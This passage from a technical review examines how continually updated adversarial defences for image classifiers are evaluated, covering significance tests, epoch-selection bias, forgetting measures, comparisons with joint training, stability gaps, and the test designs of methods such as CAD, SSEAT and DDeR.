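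A value beyond about 2 in either direction would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. When b + c is small, an evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly instead. In these two invented ImageNette cells, ALR gains 40 images, or 1.02 points:

| Right only with ALR | Right only without ALR | Disagreement | z | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 215 | 175 | 9.9% | 2.03 | 4% |
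| 410 | 370 | 19.9% | 1.43 | 15% |

Both cells would be green, but only the first change is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The two accuracies alone aren't enough to run the test, so researchers need to publish or keep a record of which images each model classified correctly. The test works for union accuracy and accuracy under one attack. For average accuracy, a model can classify an image correctly under some attacks and not others, so the evaluator has to calculate the standard error from the per-image differences.

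Passing McNemar's test means that these two trained models probably differ, but another pair of seeds might reverse the result. To test whether the training methods differ, a researcher has to train with each one several times and compare the average difference with its variation between repeats. Three repeats are rarely enough. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.87 points, the value the formula above gives for τ = 0.5 and 10% disagreement on ImageNette, an average over three repeats must exceed about 2.2 points to pass a 5% test. With five repeats, it must exceed about 1.1 points. Much of this reduction comes from a better estimate of the variation.

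If ALR did nothing, a grid of 144 tests at the 5% level would still produce about 7 positive results. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. Each cell must then pass at the 0.035% level, which requires a change of about 3.6 standard errors. On ImageNette, leaving out variation between training runs, that is 1.8 points at 10% disagreement and 2.6 points at 20%. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive in the grid to at most 5%, even when cells share models.

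The Bonferroni correction is strict enough to miss many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the cells that pass. The evaluator sorts the 144 probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 5%/144, and accepts every cell up to that point. If 60 cells pass, about 3 or fewer should be false positives on average. This guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, so it may not hold in a grid whose rows share models. A defender who picked one pair of attacks before seeing any results needs neither correction.

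### Setting the threshold from repeated runs

An evaluator can avoid guessing q and τ by measuring chance variation directly. This means repeating the fine-tuning without ALR, changing only the seed, and subtracting one run's accuracies from the other's. Any coloured cells in this second grid are false positives, because only the seed differs. The differences include both image noise and variation in fine-tuning, so they show how large a change must be to stand out from chance.

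Repeating the runs adds a moderate amount of computing time. Dai and colleagues report that fine-tuning an ℓ2-trained ImageNette model to resist StAdv as well took 0.4 hours. If other pairs take about as long, repeating all 144 would take about 58 hours. The evaluator could instead repeat 12 pairs, chosen so that each attack appears once as the initial attack and once as the new one. The evaluator should also repeat some runs with ALR, in case those vary more.

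If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.87 points, the threshold would be 1.7 points for a single cell and 3.1 points with the Bonferroni correction. The evaluator should set the threshold before looking at the results for ALR. Otherwise, they could too easily choose 1 point because it makes the grid look greener than 2 points would.

### One point at 2% and at 80%

A fixed threshold treats a rise from 2% to 3% the same as a rise from 80% to 81%. Both are 40 images on ImageNette, but they are very different in relative terms:

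| Accuracy before and after | Relative gain in accuracy | Reduction in errors | Change needed for a 10% relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 50% | 1% | 0.2 points (8 images) |
| 80% to 81% | 1.25% | 5% | 8 points (314 images) |

A relative threshold handles noise badly, although it looks fairer to weak models. Two models with 2% accuracy can disagree on at most 4% of images, which gives a standard error of up to 0.32 points. A 10% relative threshold would then colour a change of 0.2 points, which can be less than one standard error. At 80% accuracy, it would ignore a gain of 7 points, which is well above the noise. The absolute threshold of 1 point is instead stricter at low accuracy than at high accuracy. It is at least three standard errors at 2% accuracy, but only 1.4 at 80% if the models disagree on 20% of images.

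A statistical test adjusts for this automatically, but it doesn't show whether a gain is large enough to be useful. If a model's accuracy on attacked images rises from 2% to 3%, the gain may be statistically significant even though the model still fails on 97% of them.

### Choosing the best epoch

Accuracy also depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarially trained models often get worse on new images if they are trained for too long. In their main CIFAR-10 example, accuracy under ℓ∞ attack reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Researchers therefore usually save the model after every epoch and report the best one.

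If researchers use the test images to choose which epoch to report, the result is slightly too high, because chance helps determine which epoch scores best. Suppose ten epochs are equally good and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The highest measured accuracy will be about 0.6 points too high on average, or 1 point with 100 epochs. In practice, neighbouring epochs produce similar models, so the bias is usually smaller. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Rice and colleagues got 53.3% by choosing on the test images and 53.1% by choosing on separate images.

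The usual safeguard is to hold back some training images and use them to choose which checkpoint to keep, which *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes as the default. The same paper found that stopping early matters less with a lot of extra data. With 20 million generated images added to CIFAR-10, the best checkpoint came at the end of training.

Dai and colleagues test each model after every epoch against the attacks used in training and report results for the best epoch. In describing this step, they don't say which images they used. This matters more for ImageNette, which has no separate test set. Unless they held back part of the training set, they would have used the same 3,925 images to choose the epoch and to compute the final score. Their code is public, and an evaluator who reruns the experiments should first check which images were used to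 choose the epoch.

In the grids, much of the bias should cancel because both models in a cell are the best of ten epochs. Less of it cancels if one method's accuracy varies more between epochs than the other's. Comparisons between fine-tuning and training from scratch are less balanced, because training from scratch gives 100 epochs to choose from.

Choosing the epoch also adds noise. Dai and colleagues choose it for Croce and Hein's sampling, which the grids use, by testing each batch of images against one randomly drawn attack. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy under one attack and 60% under the other, and the evaluation has 31 batches, each equally likely to get either attack. The random draw alone would shift an epoch's score by about 1.8 points, which is probably more than the difference between many neighbouring epochs. Testing every image against both attacks would remove this noise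 and let the evaluator choose the epoch by union accuracy, the measure in the main grid.

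## Has the model forgotten, or was the loss unavoidable?

When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned their ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model on StAdv alone, its accuracy under ℓ2 noise fell by 24 points, which is far too much to be chance. The fine-tuning may have overwritten a defence that the model could have kept. Alternatively, defending against one attack may conflict with defending against the other, in which case some of the loss was unavoidable with any update method. Only avoidable loss should be called "forgetting", but the standard measures count both kinds.

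### The accuracy matrix and two measures

These measures come from continual learning, the study of models that learn a series of tasks one after another. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) test the model on every task after each stage of training and record the results in a matrix R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after stage i. In continual robust training, each attack takes the place of a task.

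Dai and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 sequence runs from ℓ2 noise to StAdv, then ℓ∞ noise, then ReColor. This is the matrix when the defender fine-tunes on the newest attack only, with the diagonal in bold:

| Latest training attack | Under ℓ2 | Under StAdv | Under ℓ∞ | Under ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ℓ2 | **69.70%** | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% |
| 2. StAdv | 45.45% | **54.50%** | 6.09% | 41.98% |
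| 3. ℓ∞ | 70.53% | 11.17% | **41.63%** | 63.46% |
| 4. ReColor | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | **69.03%** |

The diagonal cells give the accuracy under each attack just after the model trained on it. The cells below the diagonal show how that accuracy changed during later training, and the cells above it show robustness to attacks the model had not yet trained on.

Backward transfer is the average change from the diagonal to the last row, leaving out the final attack. With T stages, it is

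BWT = [ (R(T, 1) − R(1, 1)) + … + (R(T, T−1) − R(T−1, T−1)) ] / (T − 1)

A negative value means that later training lowered accuracy on earlier tasks. In the matrix above, the changes are −3.23 points for ℓ2, −50.57 for StAdv and −12.03 for ℓ∞, so backward transfer is −21.9. (Dai and colleagues publish the accuracies but not these summary measures, so all the values of backward transfer and the related measures below are calculated from their tables.)

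Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed a forgetting measure that starts from the highest accuracy the model has ever had on a task:

forgetting of task j = max( R(1, j), …, R(T−1, j) ) − R(T, j)

In their example, accuracy on a task goes from 70% to 80%, then 60%, and finally 50%. The model has lost 30 points from its best, but backward transfer gives a loss of only 20 because it ignores the temporary improvement. In the CIFAR-10 sequence, the two measures differ only for ℓ2, where accuracy peaked at 70.53% in the third stage. The loss from that peak is 4.06 points, compared with 3.23 under backward transfer, and the average over the three attacks is 22.2.

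Using the maximum tends to overstate forgetting because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high, as when choosing the best epoch. This bias grows with the number of measurements, so a method tested at more checkpoints will appear to forget more.

Neither average shows what happened to each attack, either. StAdv accounts for about three quarters of the total loss. Accuracy under ℓ2 noise fell from 69.7% to 45.5%, rose to 70.5%, then fell to 66.5%. The drop to 45.5% affects neither measure because the model recovered before the end.

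### Low forgetting can reflect weak learning

A defender can get a perfect score of zero on both backward transfer and forgetting by never updating the model. The ℓ2-trained model's accuracy against each attack would then stay the same, so it would still be almost defenceless against StAdv.

Chaudhry and colleagues pair their forgetting measure with a measure of failure to learn, called intransigence. It is the accuracy of a jointly trained reference model on the newest task minus the accuracy of the sequentially trained model on the same task. A positive value means the sequential model learned the task less well than the reference did.

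The table applies both ideas to the same CIFAR-10 sequence. Intransigence is an average over the three new attacks, and its reference is MAX training on all the attacks known at each stage. A different reference would shift every value in that column by the same amount.

| How the defender updates the model | Mean of diagonal | Backward transfer | Intransigence | Final average | Final union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
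| No updates | 36.3 | 0 | 28.4 | 36.28% | 1.24% |
| Newest attack only | 58.7 | −21.9 | −1.5 | 42.26% | 2.49% |
| Croce and Hein's sampling | 56.4 | −2.6 | 1.6 | 54.41% | 29.44% |
| Croce and Hein's sampling, with ALR | 61.0 | −2.8 | −4.5 | 58.85% | 34.92% |
| Worst attack per image | 58.6 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 57.71% | 36.02% |

Adding ALR to Croce and Hein's sampling changes backward transfer by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, which is well within chance variation, but the model ends with 5.5 points more union accuracy. It learned each new attack better, reaching 65.14% accuracy under StAdv in the second stage, compared with 54.27% without ALR.

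A simple identity separates the two effects:

final average accuracy = mean of the diagonal + ( (T − 1) / T ) × BWT

The mean of the diagonal measures how well the model first learned each attack, and the second term measures how its accuracy changed afterwards. ALR raised the first term by 4.6 points and lowered the second by 0.2, for a net gain of 4.4 points in final average accuracy.

Small choices in how to measure the loss can even reverse the ranking. Without ALR, accuracy under ℓ∞ noise rose by 2.64 points after the model had trained on it, and this gain offsets part of the loss under StAdv when backward transfer is the measure. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of language models that learn new facts, avoids this by treating any gain as zero. By that rule, the average loss is 3.5 points without ALR and 2.8 with it, so ALR now looks slightly better. The study also reports the largest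 single decline, and the amount of new knowledge acquired alongside the amount lost.

Relative losses favour ALR more clearly. By the end of the sequence, the model without ALR had lost 17% of the accuracy it once had under StAdv, and the model with ALR had lost 10%. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that forgetting can be small simply because the model got little right to begin with. They report the largest possible loss alongside the actual one.

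### Comparing fine-tuning with joint training

Neither measure shows whether the model could have avoided the loss. Joint training helps to answer that, because a jointly trained model sees all the attacks together and has no earlier stage to forget. The loss under an earlier attack splits into two parts:

before − after = (before − joint) + (joint − after)

The first bracketed term is the accuracy also lost under joint training, which estimates how much the attacks conflict, and the second is the accuracy lost to forgetting.

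Dai and colleagues trained joint models in three ways. Besides MAX and AVG, they used a cheaper method, Random, which draws one attack at random for each batch of images. The table shows the results for the first two attacks of three sequences:

| Model | CIFAR-10: ℓ2 | StAdv | CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ | StAdv | ImageNette: ℓ2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on first attack only | 69.70% | 2.08% | 51.44% | 14.87% | 83.95% | 10.65% |
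| Then fine-tuned on StAdv only | 45.45% | 54.50% | 31.14% | 55.88% | 77.86% | 68.31% |
| Joint, MAX | 58.65% | 57.21% | 44.96% | 53.68% | 76.87% | 77.63% |
| Joint, AVG | 62.17% | 50.92% | 30.05% | 54.40% | 77.68% | 74.32% |
| Joint, Random | 57.77% | 59.74% | 40.86% | 58.37% | 77.55% | 74.32% |

In the first CIFAR-10 sequence, the model lost 24.3 points under ℓ2 noise after fine-tuning on StAdv. Joint training also led to a loss of 7.5 to 11.9 points, depending on the method. Forgetting accounts for the remaining 12.3 to 16.7 points, or between half and about two thirds of the loss.

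The top of that range is doubtful. It comes from the AVG model, which kept the most accuracy under ℓ2 noise but scored lower under StAdv than the fine-tuned model did. It may have kept more of the old defence partly by learning less of the new one. The MAX and Random models each beat the fine-tuned model under both attacks, so the MAX model's 13.2-point lead under ℓ2 noise didn't come with lower accuracy under StAdv.

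Besides presenting the attacks in a different order, joint training lasts longer than fine-tuning and starts with a higher learning rate. Replay with Croce and Hein's sampling is a closer comparison because it uses the same starting model and the same 10 epochs as fine-tuning. It kept 57.88% accuracy under ℓ2 noise and reached 54.27% under StAdv. It learned StAdv about as well as fine-tuning on StAdv alone did, but lost only half as much accuracy under ℓ2 noise. Its loss of 11.8 points is within the range seen with joint training.

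On ImageNette, by contrast, the comparison gives no sign of forgetting. Accuracy under ℓ2 noise fell by 6.1 points after fine-tuning on StAdv, and by slightly more, 6.3 to 7.1 points, with joint training. The fine-tuned model was 6 to 9 points less accurate under StAdv than the joint models, so it might have lost more of its ℓ2 robustness if it had learned StAdv as well as they did. However, after a longer run of 25 epochs, its accuracy was higher than after the shorter run under both attacks, at 72.31% under StAdv and 78.39% under ℓ2 noise, which suggests that learning StAdv better would not have led to a greater loss.

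Clean accuracy on ImageNette also fell by 6.1 points in the 10-epoch run, from 90.22% to 84.08%. The ℓ2 budget there is weak, so most of the apparent loss of robustness may be a loss of clean accuracy.

Forgetting does appear later in the same ImageNette sequence. When the defender fine-tuned on ReColor alone in the fourth stage, accuracy under StAdv dropped from 73.10% to 54.73%. The three models trained jointly on all four attacks scored between 66.06% and 70.70% under StAdv, and all three also did better than the fine-tuned model under ReColor. At least 11 points of the loss were therefore avoidable.

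### What a joint model can and cannot prove

Dai and colleagues argue that the forgetting they observed is independent of trade-offs between attacks. Their evidence comes from the CIFAR-10 sequence that starts with ℓ∞ noise. They write that training from scratch and both replay rules can all reach at least 40% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise after the model learns StAdv, whereas fine-tuning on StAdv alone leaves accuracy at 31.14%.

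The paper's table contradicts part of this. The MAX model scores 44.96% and the Random model 40.86%, but the AVG model scores only 30.05%, lower than fine-tuning on StAdv alone. The amount of forgetting therefore depends on which model is the reference. Of the 20.3 points lost in fine-tuning, 13.8 count as forgetting when MAX is the reference and none when AVG is.

The AVG run was probably just a poor one. AVG is meant to do well on average over the attacks, but its average over these two was 42.2%, against 49.3% for MAX and 49.6% for Random. When the researchers added ReColor as a third attack, AVG's accuracy under ℓ∞ noise rose to 39.46%. If learning both StAdv and ℓ∞ noise limited a model to 30% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise, learning a third attack shouldn't raise that limit.

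The conclusion therefore still holds, although the 40% figure doesn't apply to every method. The Random model scored 9.7 points higher than the fine-tuned model under ℓ∞ noise and 2.5 points higher under StAdv. Replay with the worst attack per image scored higher still under ℓ∞ noise, at 44.13%, and reached 57.38% under StAdv. At least 13 of the 20.3 lost points were avoidable.

A joint run shows only that a model can reach that run's combination of accuracies. If the jointly trained model beats the fine-tuned model on the old attack and at least matches it on the new one, the loss was avoidable. If it does badly, the attacks may conflict or the run may have gone wrong. An evaluator should therefore use several joint runs and treat the first bracket of the formula as an upper estimate of the conflict.

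Sequential training can also outperform joint training, so a joint model's accuracy isn't an upper bound. In the sequence that starts with ℓ∞ noise, Croce and Hein's sampling with ALR reached 46.39% under ℓ∞ noise and 64.13% under StAdv, beating all three joint models under both attacks. Those joint models didn't use ALR, so the comparison isn't like for like, but the same thing can happen without such a difference. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, trained a language model on six tasks and found an average score of 55.21 after plain sequential training and 52.92 after joint training. Measured against that joint model, average forgetting would be negative.

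A cleaner experiment would change only the order of the training material, as Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) did with language models in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. They collected the successful answers a model produced during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. They trained one copy of the original model on those answers in the order they had appeared, and another copy on them in shuffled order. Both copies saw each answer once.

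Shen and colleagues measured the unrecovered loss, which is how far a model's current success rate on each question is below its best so far, averaged over questions. This loss was larger for the ordered copy than for the shuffled copy in all six settings. In one coding experiment, the losses were 12.4 and 4.3 points. The ordered copy also had the lower final success rate in four settings. In the other two, it forgot more but had learned enough to finish with a higher success rate.

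The same design would work for attacks. An evaluator could fix the number of batches for ℓ2 noise and for StAdv, then train one model on the two attacks one after the other and a second model on them in mixed order, with the same learning rates. Any conflict between the attacks would affect both models, so the difference between the models would mainly reflect forgetting.

### Recovery without replay

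In the sequence that starts with ℓ∞ noise, the defender who always trains on the newest attack sees a surprising recovery:

| Latest training attack | Accuracy under ℓ∞ noise |
|---|---|
| 1. ℓ∞ | 51.44% |
| 2. StAdv | 31.14% |
| 3. ReColor | 25.27% |
| 4. ℓ2 | 44.93% |

The model regained almost 20 points of accuracy in the last stage, although it had not trained on ℓ∞ noise since the first. Accuracy also recovered in a second version of the experiment, which used 25 epochs of fine-tuning per stage instead of 10. It fell from 51.44% to 31.34%, then rose to 33.94% and 42.72%.

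Robustness carries over between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, which explains part of the recovery. But this can't easily explain all of it, because a model trained from scratch on ℓ2 noise alone scores only 28.41% under ℓ∞ noise. The extra 16.5 points probably come from the first stage, which suggests that part of the original defence was still in the network when its accuracy had dropped to 25%. Training on StAdv and ReColor is a less likely source, since models trained on either alone score at most 7% under ℓ∞ noise.

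The ℓ2-first sequence has a similar case. Accuracy under ℓ2 noise rose from 45.45% to 70.53% when the model trained on ℓ∞ noise, whereas a model trained from scratch on ℓ∞ noise reaches only about 59%. To test the explanation properly, researchers could train an undefended model on the same later stages. If it ended up just as robust, those stages alone could explain the robustness, even if the original model retained nothing from the first stage.

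Such recoveries make "forgetting" a misleading word if it suggests that training erased something. Low accuracy shows that the model can't currently resist the attack, but not that its parameters have lost everything useful for resisting it. Harmon and colleagues give the same warning about language models: their measure may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge that the model still has. The difference matters to a defender because if part of the defence remains, a short round of fine-tuning may restore it, though until then the deployed model is as vulnerable as if the defence were gone.

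Robustness to an earlier attack does not always recover this way. Accuracy under StAdv fell from 55.88% to 12.77% when the model trained on ReColor, and later training on ℓ2 noise raised it only to 18.06%. In the other sequence, it fell from 54.50% to 11.17% and then to 3.93%.

*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) uses "forgetting" in a second technical sense. It studies image classifiers that learn a single task in a single training run, and a training image is forgotten when the model classifies it correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next. The paper points out that this has little in common with losing an earlier task while learning a later one. It also notes that a steadily falling curve can't describe an image that a model forgets and later relearns. Such a curve can't describe the ℓ∞ accuracies above either.

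### The order of the attacks

Dai and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 sequences contain the same four attacks. One runs from ℓ2 to StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor, and the other from ℓ∞ to StAdv, ReColor and ℓ2. The final models differ considerably:

| Update rule | ℓ2 first: backward transfer | Final union | ℓ∞ first: backward transfer | Final union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | −21.9 | 2.49% | −17.5 | 15.78% |
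| Croce and Hein's sampling | −2.6 | 29.44% | −3.9 | 37.23% |
| Croce and Hein's sampling, with ALR | −2.8 | 34.92% | −6.5 | 38.24% |
| Worst attack per image | −1.3 | 36.02% | −2.0 | 41.48% |

For every rule that uses replay, starting with ℓ∞ noise gives worse backward transfer but higher union accuracy. This is because the model learns ℓ∞ noise much better when it comes first, reaching about 51% accuracy under that attack, and so has more accuracy to lose. When ℓ∞ noise comes third, the replay models reach only 33% to 37% and have little to lose. Comparing backward transfer across orders can therefore favour the order in which the model learned less.

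Without replay, the result also depends heavily on which attack comes last. In the sequence that starts with ℓ∞ noise, backward transfer was −34.6 after the third stage and −17.5 after the fourth, so stopping one attack earlier would have made forgetting look about twice as severe. The last attack was ℓ2 noise, and defending against it restored much of the robustness to ℓ∞ noise, even though the defender did nothing to protect the earlier defences.

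These are only two of the 24 possible orders for four attacks, with one run each. The results show that order matters, but not which attack a defender should start with. Dai and colleagues call the choice of starting attack an open question.

### Dips between checkpoints

An evaluator who tests a model only at the end of each stage may also miss a sudden loss at the start of the next one. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested models after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks often fell sharply when a new task began, then partly recovered, a pattern they called the stability gap.

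In one experiment by De Lange and colleagues, a network learned 100 classes of images in 20 tasks and replayed a small store of earlier images. After the last task, its average accuracy over all tasks was 32.9%. They also recorded the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any time after the network had learned it. Averaged over tasks, this minimum was 0.5% when they tested after every update and 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 updates. Replay reduced how much the network had forgotten by the end, but didn't stop its accuracy on earlier tasks from briefly falling almost to zero. In a separate experiment with rotated digits, this temporary drop grew as the tasks became less alike.

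A defender can make replay much more complete by rerunning any known attack on all the training images, but this may not remove the dip. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe drop on old tasks even with a nearly ideal approximation of the joint training loss. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) describes earlier findings that the dip occurs with full replay, and even when all tasks come from the same distribution. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found sharp drops followed by partial or complete recovery in all four algorithms it tested. Keeping the replay data and the optimiser's internal state from one task to the next did not prevent the drops.

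All these studies measured ordinary accuracy or reward, so they don't show how large a dip in robust accuracy would be. Dai and colleagues suspect a related effect in their experiments, with the loss on unaltered images rising at the very beginning of fine-tuning, before their first measurement.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's matrix can record such dips if the evaluator tests more often and adds a row each time. Running several attacks after every update would be slow, but a fixed subset of images is enough to detect a large drop. With 1,000 images, the number De Lange and colleagues used for each task, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a dip of 20 points would be obvious.

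Whether a dip matters depends on how the defender deploys updates. If the old model stays in service until fine-tuning is finished, attackers never encounter the weakened one. A dip is dangerous when a system keeps learning while in use, or when the defender stops an update early to respond quickly. De Lange and colleagues warn that an adversary who controls the incoming data could cause these dips deliberately.

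### Counting the images lost and gained

Accuracy before and after an update gives only the net change. In the first matrix above, accuracy under ℓ2 noise was 69.70% after the first stage and 70.53% after the third, a gain of 83 images out of 10,000. These figures are compatible with the model having lost none of the images it originally resisted. They are also compatible with its having lost 2,947 of them and gained 3,030 others. In general, with accuracies in percent,

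max(0, before − after) ≤ share of images lost ≤ min(before, 100 − after)

Counting individual images removes this uncertainty. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) criticised differences in accuracy as a measure of forgetting and proposed measures based on individual samples. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "negative flip" for an image that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

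*Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* extends the count to adversarial attacks. An image counts as lost if the attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. The evaluator runs the attack separately on each model, as in a transfer table.

The researchers compared seven published CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ noise on 2,000 test images. Even when a new model was more robust overall than the one it replaced, it failed under attack on some images that the old model had classified correctly. These lost images made up roughly 2% to 6% of the test set. In one such update, robust accuracy rose from 58.45% to 59.35%, a net gain of 18 images, with 144 gained and 126 lost. The paper's fine-tuning method reduced the share of lost images by only 0.18 percentage points on average over ten updates.

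Adding the images lost and gained in each of those ten updates also gives a rough idea of how often two robust models disagree, with rates between 10.8% and 14.3%. The models had different designs and training methods, so two versions fine-tuned from the same starting model may well disagree less.

The size of a reported loss depends on the denominator. The 126 lost images are 6.3% of the test set but 10.8% of the images that the old model resisted. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) uses the second kind of figure because that kind shows what fraction of the model's earlier correct behaviour disappeared. The two figures differ most when the old model was weak. A model with 5% accuracy under an attack can lose at most 5% of the test set, even if it loses its entire defence.

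A language model can forget how to solve some problems while its overall accuracy stays flat. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked a model during reinforcement learning and found that accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of problems it had once solved but now got wrong kept rising. Newly solved problems offset these losses. The paper also rechecked problems that the model had once solved on every attempt, and in 21% of 1,275 checks the model now gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. Repeated attempts can reveal this partial loss, which a single attempt would record as either no change or a complete failure.

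Harmon and colleagues count lost and gained answers in the same way for multiple-choice questions, then subtract the changes they would expect from guessing. That correction doesn't suit robust accuracy, because an attacker searches for an alteration that makes the classifier fail. A language model guessing at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, but an undefended ten-class classifier can score 0% under attack, even though random guessing would give 10%.

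Chance still affects the count in other ways. Two models trained with different seeds will resist somewhat different images even if neither has forgotten anything, and repeated training runs can show how many images differ for this reason. An attack may also narrowly fail against the old model and narrowly succeed against the new one. To reduce that effect, the evaluator can run each attack several times and count an image as resisted only if every attempt fails.

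The same records can help to separate forgetting from conflict image by image. For each image lost during fine-tuning, the evaluator can check whether jointly trained models resist both the old and the new attack on it. If most of them do, learning both defences was possible for that image and the loss was probably avoidable. If none of several jointly trained models does, the two attacks may conflict on that image, and replay is less likely to help.

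## What do studies of continually updated defences test?

Dai and colleagues change the threat model at every stage and attack each updated model afresh. Five other studies of updated defences make different choices, and some report robust accuracies of 75% to 95% on CIFAR-10, far above those in Dai and colleagues' sequences. A difference in testing alone can produce a gap this large.

### Five designs and the reasons for them

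*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) describes CAD, a method for defending a classifier that runs as an online service. Web crawlers, security staff and users supply the defender with attacked images and their correct labels. The defender updates the model with only ten images per class, because waiting for thousands would leave the service exposed. CAD adds a second network, trained at the start on images attacked with PGD. For each new attack, the defender retrains only that network's final layer. A small third network sets how much weight the original classifier and the second network each get.

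In *Defense without Forgetting*, Zhou and Hua (2024) assume that privacy rules may make earlier attack data unavailable, and note that joint training needs more computation with each new attack. Their method, anisotropic and isotropic replay (AIR), therefore stores no old images. It makes substitutes from the newest attacked images, either by adding noise and random crops or by blending two images. It then trains the updated model to match the previous model's outputs on these substitutes.

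The other three methods come from overlapping groups led by Wenxuan Wang:

- SSEAT, from Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, keeps a memory of 1,000 earlier images, because storing all of them would take too much space.
- DDeR, from Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, keeps only statistics about earlier images, partly for privacy. It adds a small "router" for each attack, and another network guesses which router suits an incoming image.
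- FS-CAT, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, is for defenders who have only a few attacked images at each stage. Most experiments in the supplementary materials use at most ten per class.

| Method | What changes between stages | Attacked images | Stages and orders | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | the search method within one ℓ∞ limit; in a second sequence, also the type of limit | made against the original classifier, which never changes; one extra test with fresh attacks | nine attacks, one order per sequence | accuracy on the newest attack; average over all attacks so far |
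| AIR | unaltered images, FGSM and PGD within one ℓ∞ limit; also two PGD budgets | regenerated during training | two or three stages, easy to hard and hard to easy | final accuracy |
| SSEAT | the search method within one ℓ∞ limit | a fixed set for each attack | several sequences of five attacks | final accuracy |
| DDeR | the search method, the budget and sometimes the type of limit | a set for each attack, source model not stated | sequences of three to seven attacks, one order each | final accuracy, one stage-by-stage plot |
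| FS-CAT | much the same attacks as DDeR | small sets for each attack, source model not stated | five attacks in two orders; also seven and ten | final accuracy, one stage-by-stage plot |
| Dai and colleagues | the threat model: noise, pixel shifts, colour | regenerated against the current model | four attacks in two orders | accuracy under every attack after every stage |

### Fixed images and fresh attacks

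If researchers make attacked images once and reuse them after every update, a model can learn to classify those images without becoming harder to attack. Suppose an image consists of two measurements, both 0.2, and its correct label is "positive". The first model checks only whether the first measurement is above zero. An attacker who may change each measurement by up to 0.3 lowers the first to −0.1 and leaves the second alone, because the second measurement has no effect on this model.

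The defender now trains on the stored image (−0.1, 0.2), and the updated model uses only the second measurement. It classifies the stored image correctly, so accuracy on such images rises from 0% to 100%. But a fresh attack lowers the second measurement to −0.1, so accuracy under fresh attacks stays at 0%.

A model that misclassifies a stored image has been fooled by a permitted alteration, so stored images give reliable evidence of failure. But a defence can show no forgetting on stored images and still be defeated by a new run of the first attack.

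CAD's results suggest how large the difference can be. In the main tests, the attacker doesn't know about the defence and computes every alteration against the original classifier. Under PGD, CAD classified 94.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. When Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full access and regenerated the attacks in real time, accuracy under PGD was 51.7%. The main tests are realistic only while attackers can't study the defence. Someone who can send images to the service could use its answers to search for new alterations, as some attacks already do.

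SSEAT was also tested against attackers without access to the model, and scored 78.35% under PGD on CIFAR-10. This test seems mild, because an ordinary PGD-trained network scored 78.04%. Raising the attack budget from 8/255 to 32/255 lowered SSEAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 78.4% to 76.7%. Kaufmann and colleagues' ℓ∞ specialists, tested on a different dataset, fell to 12.9% at their largest budget.

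In one SSEAT experiment with 1,000 attacked training images per stage, the model classified about 92% of attacked test images correctly but only 78.80% of unaltered ones. The 92% can't be true robust accuracy, which never exceeds clean accuracy because an attacker can always leave an image unaltered. As in the credit-scoring study, the model may have learned to infer the label from the alterations, since the attacker computes each one to hide a particular label.

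DDeR's results raise similar doubts. After a sequence of five attacks on ImageNet, DDeR scored 70.34% on unaltered images and between 67.38% and 69.79% under the five attacks. AutoAttack, which usually does more damage than PGD alone, lowered its score by less than 2 points. In the same experiment, the plain baseline scored 58.13% under the DeepFool attack but only 49.33% on unaltered images. Testing with fresh attacks is especially important for DDeR because its protection depends on sending each image to the right router. An attacker with full access could look for alterations that mislead the network that chooses the router.

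On CIFAR-10, FS-CAT scored 70.77% under AutoAttack after training on about 100 attacked images per stage. The top ℓ∞ model on RobustBench in March 2021 scored 66.56%. FS-CAT's score would be remarkable for so few training images if the test used fresh attacks, but the supplementary materials don't explain how the researchers made the test images.

### Different searches within one limit

FGSM is the one-step version of PGD. At the same budget, both attacks search the same set of alterations, so a model has one true robust accuracy for both. Learning to resist PGD after FGSM is therefore a much smaller change than learning to resist pixel shifts after noise.

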